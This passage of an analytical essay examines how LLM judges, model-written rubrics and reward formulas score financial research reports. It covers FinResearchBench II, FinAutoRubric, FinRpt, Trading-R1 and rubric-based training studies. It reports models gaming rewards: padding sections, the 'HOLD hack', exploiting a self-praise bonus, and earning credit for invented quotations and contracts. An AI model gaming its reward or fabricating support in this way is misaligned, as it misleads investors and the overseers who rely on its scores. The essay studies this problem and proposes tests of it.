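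The latest test suggests otherwise, at least for long documents. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 machine learning conference submissions in both a confident and a cautious style, with instructions to keep the scientific content the same. Six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, then reviewed the papers. Confident wording had a strong and consistent effect on the reviews, while differences between native and non-native English mattered much less.

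Part of this effect may be a penalty for extreme caution. The original papers had 1.5 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, the confident versions 0.8 and the cautious versions 13.6. The cautious versions also scored lower on an automatic check of whether the facts had stayed the same (0.895 against 0.965), though removing the hedging and emphatic phrases raised that score to 0.935. A stock report that hedges nine times as often as usual might deserve a lower grade because it is tedious to read.

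Newer judges have improved in other ways. Earlier LLM judges were known to change their verdicts when two answers swapped places, but Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found that judges from 2026 hardly do. The study also tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing any text. These cost a small fraction as much as LLM judges, which makes them attractive for grading thousands of reports, but they were more biased. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. The tests didn't include hedging.

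Training can add to the problem. Developers often penalise long answers to prevent padding, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that this penalty removes hedges that the models scoring the answers already mark down. The paper didn't directly test whether training then increases reliance on stated confidence.

None of these tests used stock reports, and "one chance in four of losing 30%" expresses a different kind of caution from "I'm not sure". A judge might reward the first and penalise the second. Developers can test this by rewriting a report such as Answer C in both styles, with the same numbers and probabilities, and comparing the grades.

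## Rubrics written by models: FinResearchBench II and FinAutoRubric

Experts wrote the criteria for PRBench and Finance Agent question by question, which is slow and expensive. A developer can instead have one model write the rubric and other models check it. *FinResearchBench II* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) keeps only criteria on which three LLM judges always agree. This probably favours criteria about what a report contains over criteria about whether its argument is sound. *FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses models to build rubrics from expert-written principles, and some of the criteria require a firm conclusion along with the case against it.

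### Criteria drawn from ten systems' reports

Luan and colleagues published their benchmark in July 2026. They began with 104 questions that users had asked a financial research service in Chinese. Many called for a recommendation. One user asked whether Aluminum Corporation of China had long-term investment value, and another asked for advice on Luxshare Precision with a target price.

Ten commercial research systems answered every question. Language models then wrote yes-or-no criteria based on the ten reports for each question, about 139 per question and 14,450 in all. The criteria cover comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability.

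A rubric made this way is unlikely to include a criterion for anything that none of the ten systems did. If no report gave the chance of reaching its target price, for example, a model would probably not propose a criterion about it. The rubric can also pick up mistakes from the reports. If one report cited an invented contract, a model could write a criterion that rewards discussing it.

### Two filters

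GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro then judged the reports against the criteria. A criterion passed the first filter only if all three judges agreed on each of the ten reports, though their verdict could differ from one report to the next. The second filter removed criteria that all ten reports met or all ten failed, because these can't distinguish between the systems.

| Stage | Criteria left | Share of candidates | Average per question |
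|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Candidates | 14,450 | 100% | 138.9 |
| Judges agree on all ten reports | 3,687 | 25.5% | 35.5 |
| Criterion separates the reports | 2,600 | 18.0% | 25.0 |

The first filter is strict because a criterion survives only if the judges agree on all ten reports. If they agree on any one report with probability u, and the reports are independent, the criterion survives with probability u¹⁰, which is 90% at 99% agreement, 35% at 90% and 11% at 80%. A criterion that is slightly open to interpretation is therefore much less likely to survive than a clear one.

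To check the model judges, Luan and colleagues had three financial analysts, each with about ten years' experience, make 4,052 of the same decisions. When the analysts and the models were each unanimous, the two groups reached the same verdict 98.7% of the time. But the analysts disagreed with one another on about one in six of the decisions on which the models were unanimous, so some criteria that models judge unanimously are debatable to experts. Luan and colleagues call the surviving criteria "gold", by which they mean reproducible and informative, not proven correct.

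### What the filters do to balance and conviction

Luan and colleagues don't print any of their criteria and don't seem to have released them, so the effect on hedging and conviction has to be inferred. In one test, the same judge model marked the same reports three times, and its verdicts changed at least once in 10.0% of cases for insight and 6.9% for instruction following. If votes on each report split at the same rates, 35% of insight criteria and 49% of instruction-following criteria would pass the first filter. Different models probably disagree more often than one model disagrees with itself, so the true pass rates are likely to be lower.

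The made-up criteria below show how the filters could treat a question about whether to buy a share.

| Criterion | Would the judges agree? | Would it separate the reports? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a target price | Yes | Yes, if some reports leave it out | Kept |
| Discusses the new contract | Yes | Yes, if only some reports do | Kept, even if the contract is invented |
| Mentions that the share could fall | Yes | No, if every report does | Dropped |
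| States the chance of reaching the target | Yes | No, if no report does | Dropped |
| Gives evidence that justifies the target | Often not | Probably | Dropped |

Answer B, the buy based on an invented contract, would meet both of the remaining criteria. Answer C, the buy with three weighted scenarios, would meet one, and Answer A, which leaves the decision to the investor, would meet neither. The judges couldn't correct this, because their prompt contains only the question, the report and the criterion. Real rubrics have about 25 criteria per question, so a single bad one would affect the score less.

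The second filter removed 1,087 criteria that had passed the first, 1,056 because every report met them and 31 because none did. The 1,056 probably include generic requirements such as mentioning risks. Removing those discourages noncommittal hedging, because a report no longer earns points for a caveat that every other report also contains. But if all ten reports gave a rating, the filter would also remove the criterion for giving one.

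This hardly matters for ranking the ten systems. Moonshot AI's Kimi came first and Perplexity last with or without the second filter, which only widened the gap between them from 25.6 to 36.4 percentage points. It could matter if a developer used the remaining criteria as a training reward, because a model could stop giving ratings or mentioning risks without losing any points. A criterion that every answer meets doesn't affect training at first, but would penalise any later answer that failed it. A developer should therefore put these criteria back before training.

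### FinAutoRubric: expert principles and model research

Lee and colleagues' September 2026 method doesn't derive criteria from the reports under evaluation. It works in four steps:

1. Experts write ten general principles for good investment research. Models turn them into a bank of 200 common tasks with 1,224 reusable criteria, and experts screen the tasks.
2. For a new question, a model separates the type of task from details such as the company and the period, and looks for a matching task in the bank.
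3. A writer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, researches the correct figures using only sources from before a cutoff date. A reviewer, Claude Opus 5, reopens the sources and repeats the calculations.
4. A program checks that the points add up to 100 and that more than half go to what the user asked for. If the rubric still breaks a rule after repairs, a person has to step in.

Two of the principles directly concern conviction and hedging. One requires answers about decisions to connect the evidence to a conclusion, and 110 of the 200 tasks have at least one criterion based on it. The other requires answers to present the strongest alternative view when uncertainty affects the judgement, and 64 tasks have a criterion based on it.

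Both appear in the task for credit reports, which assess whether a borrower can repay its debt and whether the debt is fairly priced. One criterion is that the report "commits to a supported credit or investment-value conclusion" and compares it with current market pricing or another baseline. The next requires the main risks, a concrete counter-case and observable developments that would invalidate the view. If a rubric for share recommendations had the same two criteria, Answer A would fail the first and Answer B the second. Answer C would nearly meet both, since it has a bear case and lists what would change the recommendation.

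For questions with more than one defensible answer, the writer model lists acceptable conclusions and the factual errors that would disqualify an answer. The conclusion initially gets 6/13 of the points, and the evidence and reasoning get the rest, though a later review can change the split. Under the initial split, a bare "buy" could earn at most 46% of the points, while a well-argued discussion without a verdict could earn up to 54%.

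### What analysts preferred in a blind review

Lee and colleagues asked three in-house analysts to compare expert rubrics with generated ones for 45 questions, without telling them which was which. The questions came from Finance Agent, BigFinanceBench and FrontierFinance, a Samaya Research benchmark in which experts mark each criterion as must-have or informational.

| Benchmark | Preferred the generated rubric | Tie | Preferred the expert rubric |
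|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BigFinanceBench | 32 | 4 | 9 |
| FrontierFinance | 42 | 1 | 2 |
| Finance Agent | 33 | 2 | 10 |
| **Total** | **107** | **7** | **21** |

The analysts agreed more about which rubrics they preferred than about why. One liked rubrics that stayed close to the question and gave more weight to the final answer, while another wanted credit for each step of a calculation. The third objected that one expert rubric would give half the points to an answer that stopped halfway and was useless to the reader. A rubric with this flaw can also give points to an evasive stock report.

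The generated rubrics had faults too. For a question mostly about how a share price reacted to a new chief executive, one gave half its points to the executive's name and start date.

Some of the expert rubrics contained errors. In a BigFinanceBench rubric on the retailer QVC, one criterion gave annual earnings as 888 million dollars, but another required dividing the company's debt by 880 million. The expected result of 7.45 is correct only with 888 million, so no answer could consistently satisfy both criteria.

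The preference for generated rubrics seems to conflict with *RubricBench* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested rubrics on 1,147 pairs of answers and found that models wrote considerably worse ones than people did. But Lee and colleagues gave their models expert principles, web access and a reviewer. Most of their 45 questions also asked for facts or calculations, such as QVC's leverage or Tesla's latest quarterly revenue, and none seems to have asked for a buy, hold or sell rating. The review is therefore good evidence that models can write answer keys, but it provides little evidence about whether they can write rubrics for recommendations.

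Lee and colleagues' comparison of methods for generating rubrics shows why rubrics need the correct figures. Qworld, another method, included 91.8% of the requirements in BigFinanceBench's expert rubrics but gave the expert's expected value for only 24.1%. FinAutoRubric included fewer requirements, 77.7%, but gave the expected value for 60.8%. It also ranked answers more like the expert rubrics did than Qworld, whose ranking was the least similar of the six methods.

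If a criterion requires a leverage ratio but doesn't include the correct one, a response can earn credit for any confident number. This is hard to avoid with a target price, because nobody knows the correct value when writing the rubric. A criterion can at most test how the analyst arrived at the target, and LLM judges agree less about that kind of question.

Lee and colleagues had three judges score six models on 100 new questions. The judges' average scores for each model were closer together on numerical criteria than on other kinds. Their standard deviation was 0.8 to 1.8 points on numerical criteria, 2.3 to 7.0 points on criteria about judgement, and 4.0 to 7.8 points on criteria about facts that aren't numbers. If Luan and colleagues' filter were applied to these rubrics, the numerical criteria would probably survive most often.

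All six models scored highest on judgement criteria. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 86.5% on these and 70.3% on numerical criteria. The models may be better at arguing than at calculating, but judgement criteria may also be easier to meet because they accept any well-supported conclusion.

### Separating a mentioned risk from an analysed one

A yes-or-no criterion has to draw the line somewhere. If a report only has to mention a risk, one sentence earns full credit, and if it has to analyse the risk thoroughly, a reasonable but incomplete analysis earns nothing. Xiao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *FinanceHarness*, use a five-point scale instead. The Google-led study includes a benchmark, FinanceGym, with 400 questions and 2,464 criteria that models wrote and experts checked. An LLM judge scores each criterion from 0 to 4:

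| Score | Xiao and colleagues' label | Illustration for the risk of losing a large customer |
|---:|---|---|
| 0 | Not addressed | The report doesn't mention it |
| 1 | Mentioned | "The company depends on a few customers" |
| 2 | Partial | Names the customer |
| 3 | Substantive | Estimates the effect on sales and on the share's value |
| 4 | Fully grounded | Also supports the estimate with reliable sources |

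Suppose a rubric covers four risks. One report mentions all four in a sentence each, and another analyses two fully but omits the others. If mentioning a risk is enough to meet its criterion, the first report scores 100% and the second 50%. On the 0 to 4 scale, the first scores 4 out of 16 (25%) and the second 8 out of 16 (50%).

The scale is less effective against hedging about the future. Some of FinanceGym's criteria concern facts a model could find before a cutoff date, and others concern developments that only became known later. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 50.1% on the first kind but 9.9% on the second. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score on later developments in the main comparison, at 12.8%. A report that briefly mentioned every development as a possibility could get 1 point out of 4 for each, or 25%, without predicting any of them. A developer could prevent this by giving no credit for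 an outcome unless the report called it likely.

FinanceGym's judge has a better chance of detecting an invented contract than Luan and colleagues' judges, because it receives evidence from before and after the cutoff date. The system that writes the reports also reviews its own drafts, and the model must attribute or soften claims it can't connect to a source. Softening could turn "the company signed a contract" into "the company may have signed a contract", but the target price might still depend on a contract that doesn't exist.

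Xiao and colleagues also used generated criteria to train a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, on 172 examples that models had prepared without human help. The criteria made up 60% of the reward. The other 40% came from an LLM judge's assessment of the report's coherence and grounding and of the agent's research process. The model's FinanceGym score rose from 32.4% to 32.8%, a gain smaller than the 0.8-point standard error of the original score.

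## Training models on ratings and rubrics: FinRpt and Trading-R1

Developers can also use share prices to train a model. Two projects from 2025, FinRpt-Gen and Trading-R1, rewarded small models for ratings that matched price movements, and for features of the text. Both projects' rewards push a model to take a position, but neither project's reward depends on whether the model's reasons are true. Experiments outside finance show that models trained on rubrics learn to game them. No one seems to have published a test of whether finance rubrics make a model more evasive or more overconfident.

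### FinRpt-Gen: reasons that fit a known outcome

*FinRpt* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of 6,825 reports on companies in China's CSI 800 index, dated at ten weekly points from 3 September to 5 November 2024. GPT-4o wrote the reports, working as nine agents with separate jobs such as summarising the accounts or listing the risks.

The correct rating for a share was "buy" if it beat the CSI 300 index over the next three weeks and "sell" if it didn't, with no "hold" option. Those three weeks were already over, so the correct rating was known. Whenever GPT-4o gave the wrong one, the system made it try again until it gave the right one. GPT-4o then used recent professional reports to improve the text, and was told not to change the rating.

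Every example therefore shows an analyst committing to a rating that proved correct. In the later tests, GPT-4o's ratings were right only 51% of the time, so it probably had to redo about half of the reports, having first drawn the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. A model that imitates such reports may learn to argue firmly for conclusions that the evidence doesn't support. This problem doesn't seem to be visible in the text, since three senior analysts rated 30 of the reports at 4.20 out of 5 on average, against 4.30 for 30 reports by human experts.

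The risk section also leaves little room to express doubt, because its agent has to list at least three risks in no more than ten words each. For the liquor maker Kweichow Moutai, the list included "Policy fluctuation risks" and "Public opinion risks", which could apply to almost any company.

Jin and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to imitate the reports. They then used reinforcement learning on the agent that writes the investment case and the rating. It wrote 16 answers for each prompt, and each answer earned

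reward = 0.6 × (1 if the rating is right, 0 if not) + 0.2 × ROUGE-1 + 0.2 × ROUGE-L

The two ROUGE scores measure how much wording the answer shares with the report in the dataset. ROUGE-1 counts single words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order. So 60% of the reward depends on the rating, and the rest depends on how closely the answer's wording matches a report whose author had several chances to get the rating right.

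Jin and colleagues evaluate reports with 11 measures. Five are automatic:

| Measure | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reports in the required format | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Rating right | 48% | 54% | 55% |
| Shared wording (ROUGE-L) | 34.5 | 48.8 | 49.1 |
| Similar meaning (BERTScore) | 72.7 | 82.2 | 82.4 |
| Quantity of numbers, relative to the dataset's report | 84.3% | 94.5% | 95.2% |

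Imitation produced nearly all of the gain. The accuracy figures come from 100 reports, so reinforcement learning added one correct rating, and the standard error is about five percentage points. All 100 reports must also have the same date, because the test period includes only one possible date, 5 November. XuanYuan-13B, the weakest model in the comparison, was right 33% of the time, so reversing all its ratings would have given 67% accuracy, higher than any of the trained models.

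For the other six measures, GPT-4o compares pairs of reports on their financial figures, news, company and industry analysis, investment case, risks and writing. The fully trained model did slightly better overall than the same system running on GPT-4o, with an average win rate of 0.69 against 0.67 (counting ties as half a win). But it did worse (0.59 against 0.66) on the investment case, which measures whether sound reasoning supports the recommendation. There are no such results for the model after imitation alone, so we can't tell whether reinforcement learning weakened its arguments.

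None of the 11 measures tests whether a report's confidence is justified, and the one that counts numbers scores an invented figure the same as a real one.

### Trading-R1: structure, evidence and decision

Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Trading-R1*, trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on about 100,000 examples from January 2024 to May 2025, covering 12 large American companies and two index funds. The three training stages focused on a report's structure, its evidence and its decision. Each stage combined imitation with reinforcement learning.

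The reasoning that Trading-R1 learned to imitate was also written after the recommendations. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini supplied recommendations but not their full reasoning, so other models worked out steps that could have led to each recommendation.

The structure reward is highest for five to seven sections with headings, bullet points, bold text and tables. The evidence reward scores each bullet point as

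0.4 × opinion + 0.35 × (1 if it has a quotation) + 0.25 × (1 if it has a source)

The opinion part is 1 if the opinion is 15 to 90 words long and comes with both a quotation and a source, but at most 0.3 if either is missing. The printed formula includes no check that the source exists or contains the quotation, so a bullet point about an invented contract, with a made-up quotation and source, can score 1.00. An honest opinion with no citation scores at most 0.12.

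The formula then combines the bullet points' scores with a harmonic mean, which gives low scores extra influence. In a section with five bullet points, one uncited bullet point lowers the section's score from 1.00 to 0.58. A model that makes a sound judgement but has nothing to quote can raise its score a lot by making up a quotation.

One of the paper's sample reports, on Microsoft, makes an obvious error in a bullet point that cites a source. It says that the share's 50-day average price is "now above" its 200-day average, which traders call a golden cross and read as a sign to buy. But the same sentence gives the 50-day average as $388.54 and the 200-day average as $411.72. The bullet point still meets the formula's requirements, which are only an opinion, a quotation and a source.

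### Labels from volatility, and a penalty for holding

The decision reward requires a correct rating for each share on each day. Xiao and colleagues calculate the share's return over 3, 7 and 15 days and divide each return by its volatility, meaning how much such returns have varied recently. A 4% gain counts as 2.0 if the volatility is 2%, but as 0.5 if it is 8%. They add the three results with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and rank each share's days by the total. The top 15% of days are rated strong buy, the next 32% buy, then 38% hold, 12% sell and 3% strong sell.

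The text describes these as future returns, but the printed algorithm compares each day's price with earlier prices. If the training code did the same, the labels reflected the share's recent price moves. The model could calculate those moves from the 15 days of prices in its input, and would have learned to follow trends rather than forecast.

The reward for a decision depends on the label. The last column below gives the average reward for always making the same recommendation, calculated from the mix of labels.

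| Recommendation | Strong sell (3%) | Sell (12%) | Hold (38%) | Buy (32%) | Strong buy (15%) | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Strong sell | 1.00 | 0.75 | −1.25 | −2.00 | −2.25 | −1.33 |
| Sell | 0.75 | 1.00 | −0.75 | −1.50 | −2.00 | −0.92 |
| Hold | −1.50 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.50 | −0.33 |
| Buy | −1.75 | −1.25 | −0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | −0.06 |
| Strong buy | −2.00 | −1.50 | −1.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 | −0.33 |
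| None | −1.50 | −1.50 | −1.50 | −1.50 | −1.50 | −1.50 |

It is unclear whether wrong bullish calls are penalized more than wrong bearish ones. Xiao and colleagues say they are, because markets fall faster than they rise, and give a penalty of 2.25 for a strong buy that should have been a strong sell. In the printed table, the penalty for that mistake is 2.00, and the penalty for the opposite mistake is 2.25. Swapping the table's rows and columns would fix this mismatch, but then the penalties for holding would no longer match the text.

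As printed, the table makes "buy" the best answer for a model with no information about a share, even though "hold" is the most common label. Swapping the rows and columns makes "buy" and "hold" almost equal, at −0.19 and −0.18.

On either reading of the reward table, holding scores poorly when a model can't tell whether the right label is buy or sell. If each is 50% likely, a buy earns −0.13 on average and a hold earns −1.00. With the table swapped, the averages are −0.25 and −0.75. The reward does discourage exaggeration in one respect, since a strong buy has a higher expected reward than an ordinary buy only if the model gives the strong-buy label a probability above 50%.

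Xiao and colleagues tested the model on five of the companies and one index fund from June to August 2024. Averaged over the six, the share of calls in the right direction was 47% for an untrained Qwen model of the same size, 58% after imitation alone, 55% after reinforcement learning alone and 62% after the full training. GPT-4.1 got 59%. These are small differences for six related investments over one summer, and the test had no always-buy baseline. The training data left out the test months but included later news and prices for the same companies.

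### Answers A, B and C under the two rewards

Neither FinRpt nor Trading-R1 scored the evasive Answer A, the fabricated Answer B or the scenario-based Answer C, but their formulas give a rough idea of how each would score.

For FinRpt, suppose Answers A and B score 0.50 on both ROUGE measures and Answer C scores 0.45, because the prompt used to generate the dataset's reports doesn't ask for scenarios. For Trading-R1, suppose all three answers have a perfect structure and the three rewards count equally (Xiao and colleagues don't set the weights). Answers A and B attach a quotation and a source to every bullet point. Answer C does so in four of its five sections. The fifth, on scenarios, contains its own estimates, so there is nothing to quote.

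| Answer | FinRpt: share beats the index | FinRpt: share trails it | Trading-R1: label is buy | Trading-R1: label is hold | Trading-R1: label is sell |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.20 | 3.00 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.78 | 0.18 | 2.76 | 1.01 | 0.51 |

Answer B scores at least as well as the other two in every column. It loses no points for its invented contract, while Answer C loses points for stating how uncertain its recommendation is. In FinRpt, a wrong rating earns no less than a missing one, so a model should always guess. In Trading-R1, Answer B outscores Answer A even when the correct label is "sell", and scores lower only when the correct label is "strong sell".

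Both rewards therefore discourage noncommittal hedging but do almost nothing to discourage unsupported conviction. A reward for well-calibrated probabilities would help Answer C. *FinZero* (2025), which trains a model to forecast financial time series, moves toward this by having the model state its confidence and using that confidence in reinforcement learning.

### How models game rewards in practice

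Xiao and colleagues saw reward gaming in their first attempt, Trading-R0. It combined rewards for format and for market results, and set narrow limits on the format, such as 160 to 220 words for each section of the model's reasoning. The model filled sections with boilerplate and padding. Some outputs had clean headings and evenly sized sections, but the analysis was "nonsensical or missing entirely". The reward also penalized what Xiao and colleagues call the "HOLD hack", in which a model recommends "hold" although the share moves enough to justify a buy or sell call. They don't report how often either problem occurred. For Trading-R1, they rewarded format and results in separate stages and loosened the limits.

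Studies in medicine and science have measured gaming more carefully, by having an independent judge grade the same answers as the training judge. *Rubric Dropout* trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. On a separate set of medical questions, GPT-4o-mini's score for the model rose to 72%. The score from a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined. The gap between the judges grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. In science, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

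At each checkpoint, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of criteria newly marked as met by the training judge that a panel of three frontier models unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

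The most common mistake was accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion. A judge of stock reports might likewise accept a report that contains only the target price when the criterion is "gives a target price and derives it from a valuation". Even with the strong judge, the imbalance in the medical rubrics showed in the results. The share of criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for those that reward including something, but fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for those about avoiding something.

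*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* comes closest to showing cause and effect, because it changes one thing at a time. In one run, a small Qwen model earned a bonus whenever it praised its own answer. Its score on the medical benchmark HealthBench fell from 42.8 to 36.1, while the same training without the bonus raised the score to 47.4. In two of the eight settings tested, the model didn't learn to exploit the bonus. Models discovered a bonus sooner when good answers already tended to have the rewarded feature. If good stock reports usually sound decisive, a model may quickly discover that a judge favors decisive language.

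The same paper cites *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025) as a case in which developers had already seen models exploit their judges. Mahmoud and colleagues, citing *Chasing the Tail* (2025), say that reward errors do the most harm among the highest-scoring answers, which training reinforces.

*Rubric Dropout* offers a partial remedy by ignoring a random selection of criteria at each training step so that the model can't rely on any one of them. Ignoring about half the criteria raised the scores that the stronger judge gave the 8-billion-parameter model late in training by 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. However, dropping criteria at random doesn't change the average incentive, so it won't correct a rubric whose weights favour an evasive report over an honest attempt at a rating.

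### The experiment that is missing

These studies show that models exploit rubrics, but they don't show whether a finance rubric leads to more hedging or more false confidence. Bansal and colleagues used their finance rubric to train a model to rewrite search queries, a task that involves no recommendation. The FinanceHarness study did train a model that writes financial reports, but its small gain in overall score doesn't show whether either failure became more common.

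The closest controlled evidence comes from *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), which trained models to answer questions and state their confidence. Across a range of reward schemes, models went from relatively overconfident at one end to relatively underconfident at the other. Some badly designed schemes also made models less accurate on hard questions than training for accuracy alone. The choice of reward can therefore raise or lower stated confidence, though a confidence score is much simpler than a stock report.

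A direct test would be to train copies of one base model on rubrics that differ only in the weights on caution and commitment. The 50-point rubrics below are a hypothetical example in which Answer A meets all the caution criteria and none of the commitment criteria, Answer B does the reverse, and each earns half of the remaining points.

| Rubric | Caution | Commitment | Other criteria | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
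|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Favours caution | 25 | 5 | 20 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Balanced | 15 | 15 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Favours commitment | 5 | 25 | 20 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

Answer C gets full marks under all three, so a model that can write it can't score higher with any other answer. The experiment would show what a model does when it can't write Answer C. Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, since doubling every weight would change nothing.

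The companies, the number of training steps and the remaining criteria should be the same for every copy. Each rubric needs several training runs, since two runs with the same rubric can give different results. Mahmoud and colleagues had the resources for only one run per setting. Running each rubric with both a weak and a strong judge would help separate the effect of the weights from that of the judge's mistakes.

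The test reports should cover companies that were not in the training data, on dates after the base model's training data ends. For each company, the model would write one report from a complete set of documents and another from a set missing something essential, such as the latest accounts. Evasion is the share of reports from complete documents that give no rating, or a hold with no valuation to support it. Overconfidence is the share of reports from incomplete documents that give a firm rating, together with the number of claims that appear in no source. People or a separate judge with access to the documents should do the counting, because the model has learned to write reports that the training judge scores highly.

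With about 200 reports per rubric, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in evasion from 10% to 20%. Detecting a difference in rating accuracy between 55% and 60% would take many more, about 1,500 independent calls per rubric. Researchers could therefore measure evasion and invented support within days of training, but judging calibration would take several years of market results.

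If evasion rose only under the rubric that favours caution, and invented support rose only under the one that favours commitment, the rubric weights would be the likely cause. If every copy changed in the same direction, the more likely cause would be the judge, the shared criteria or the base model.
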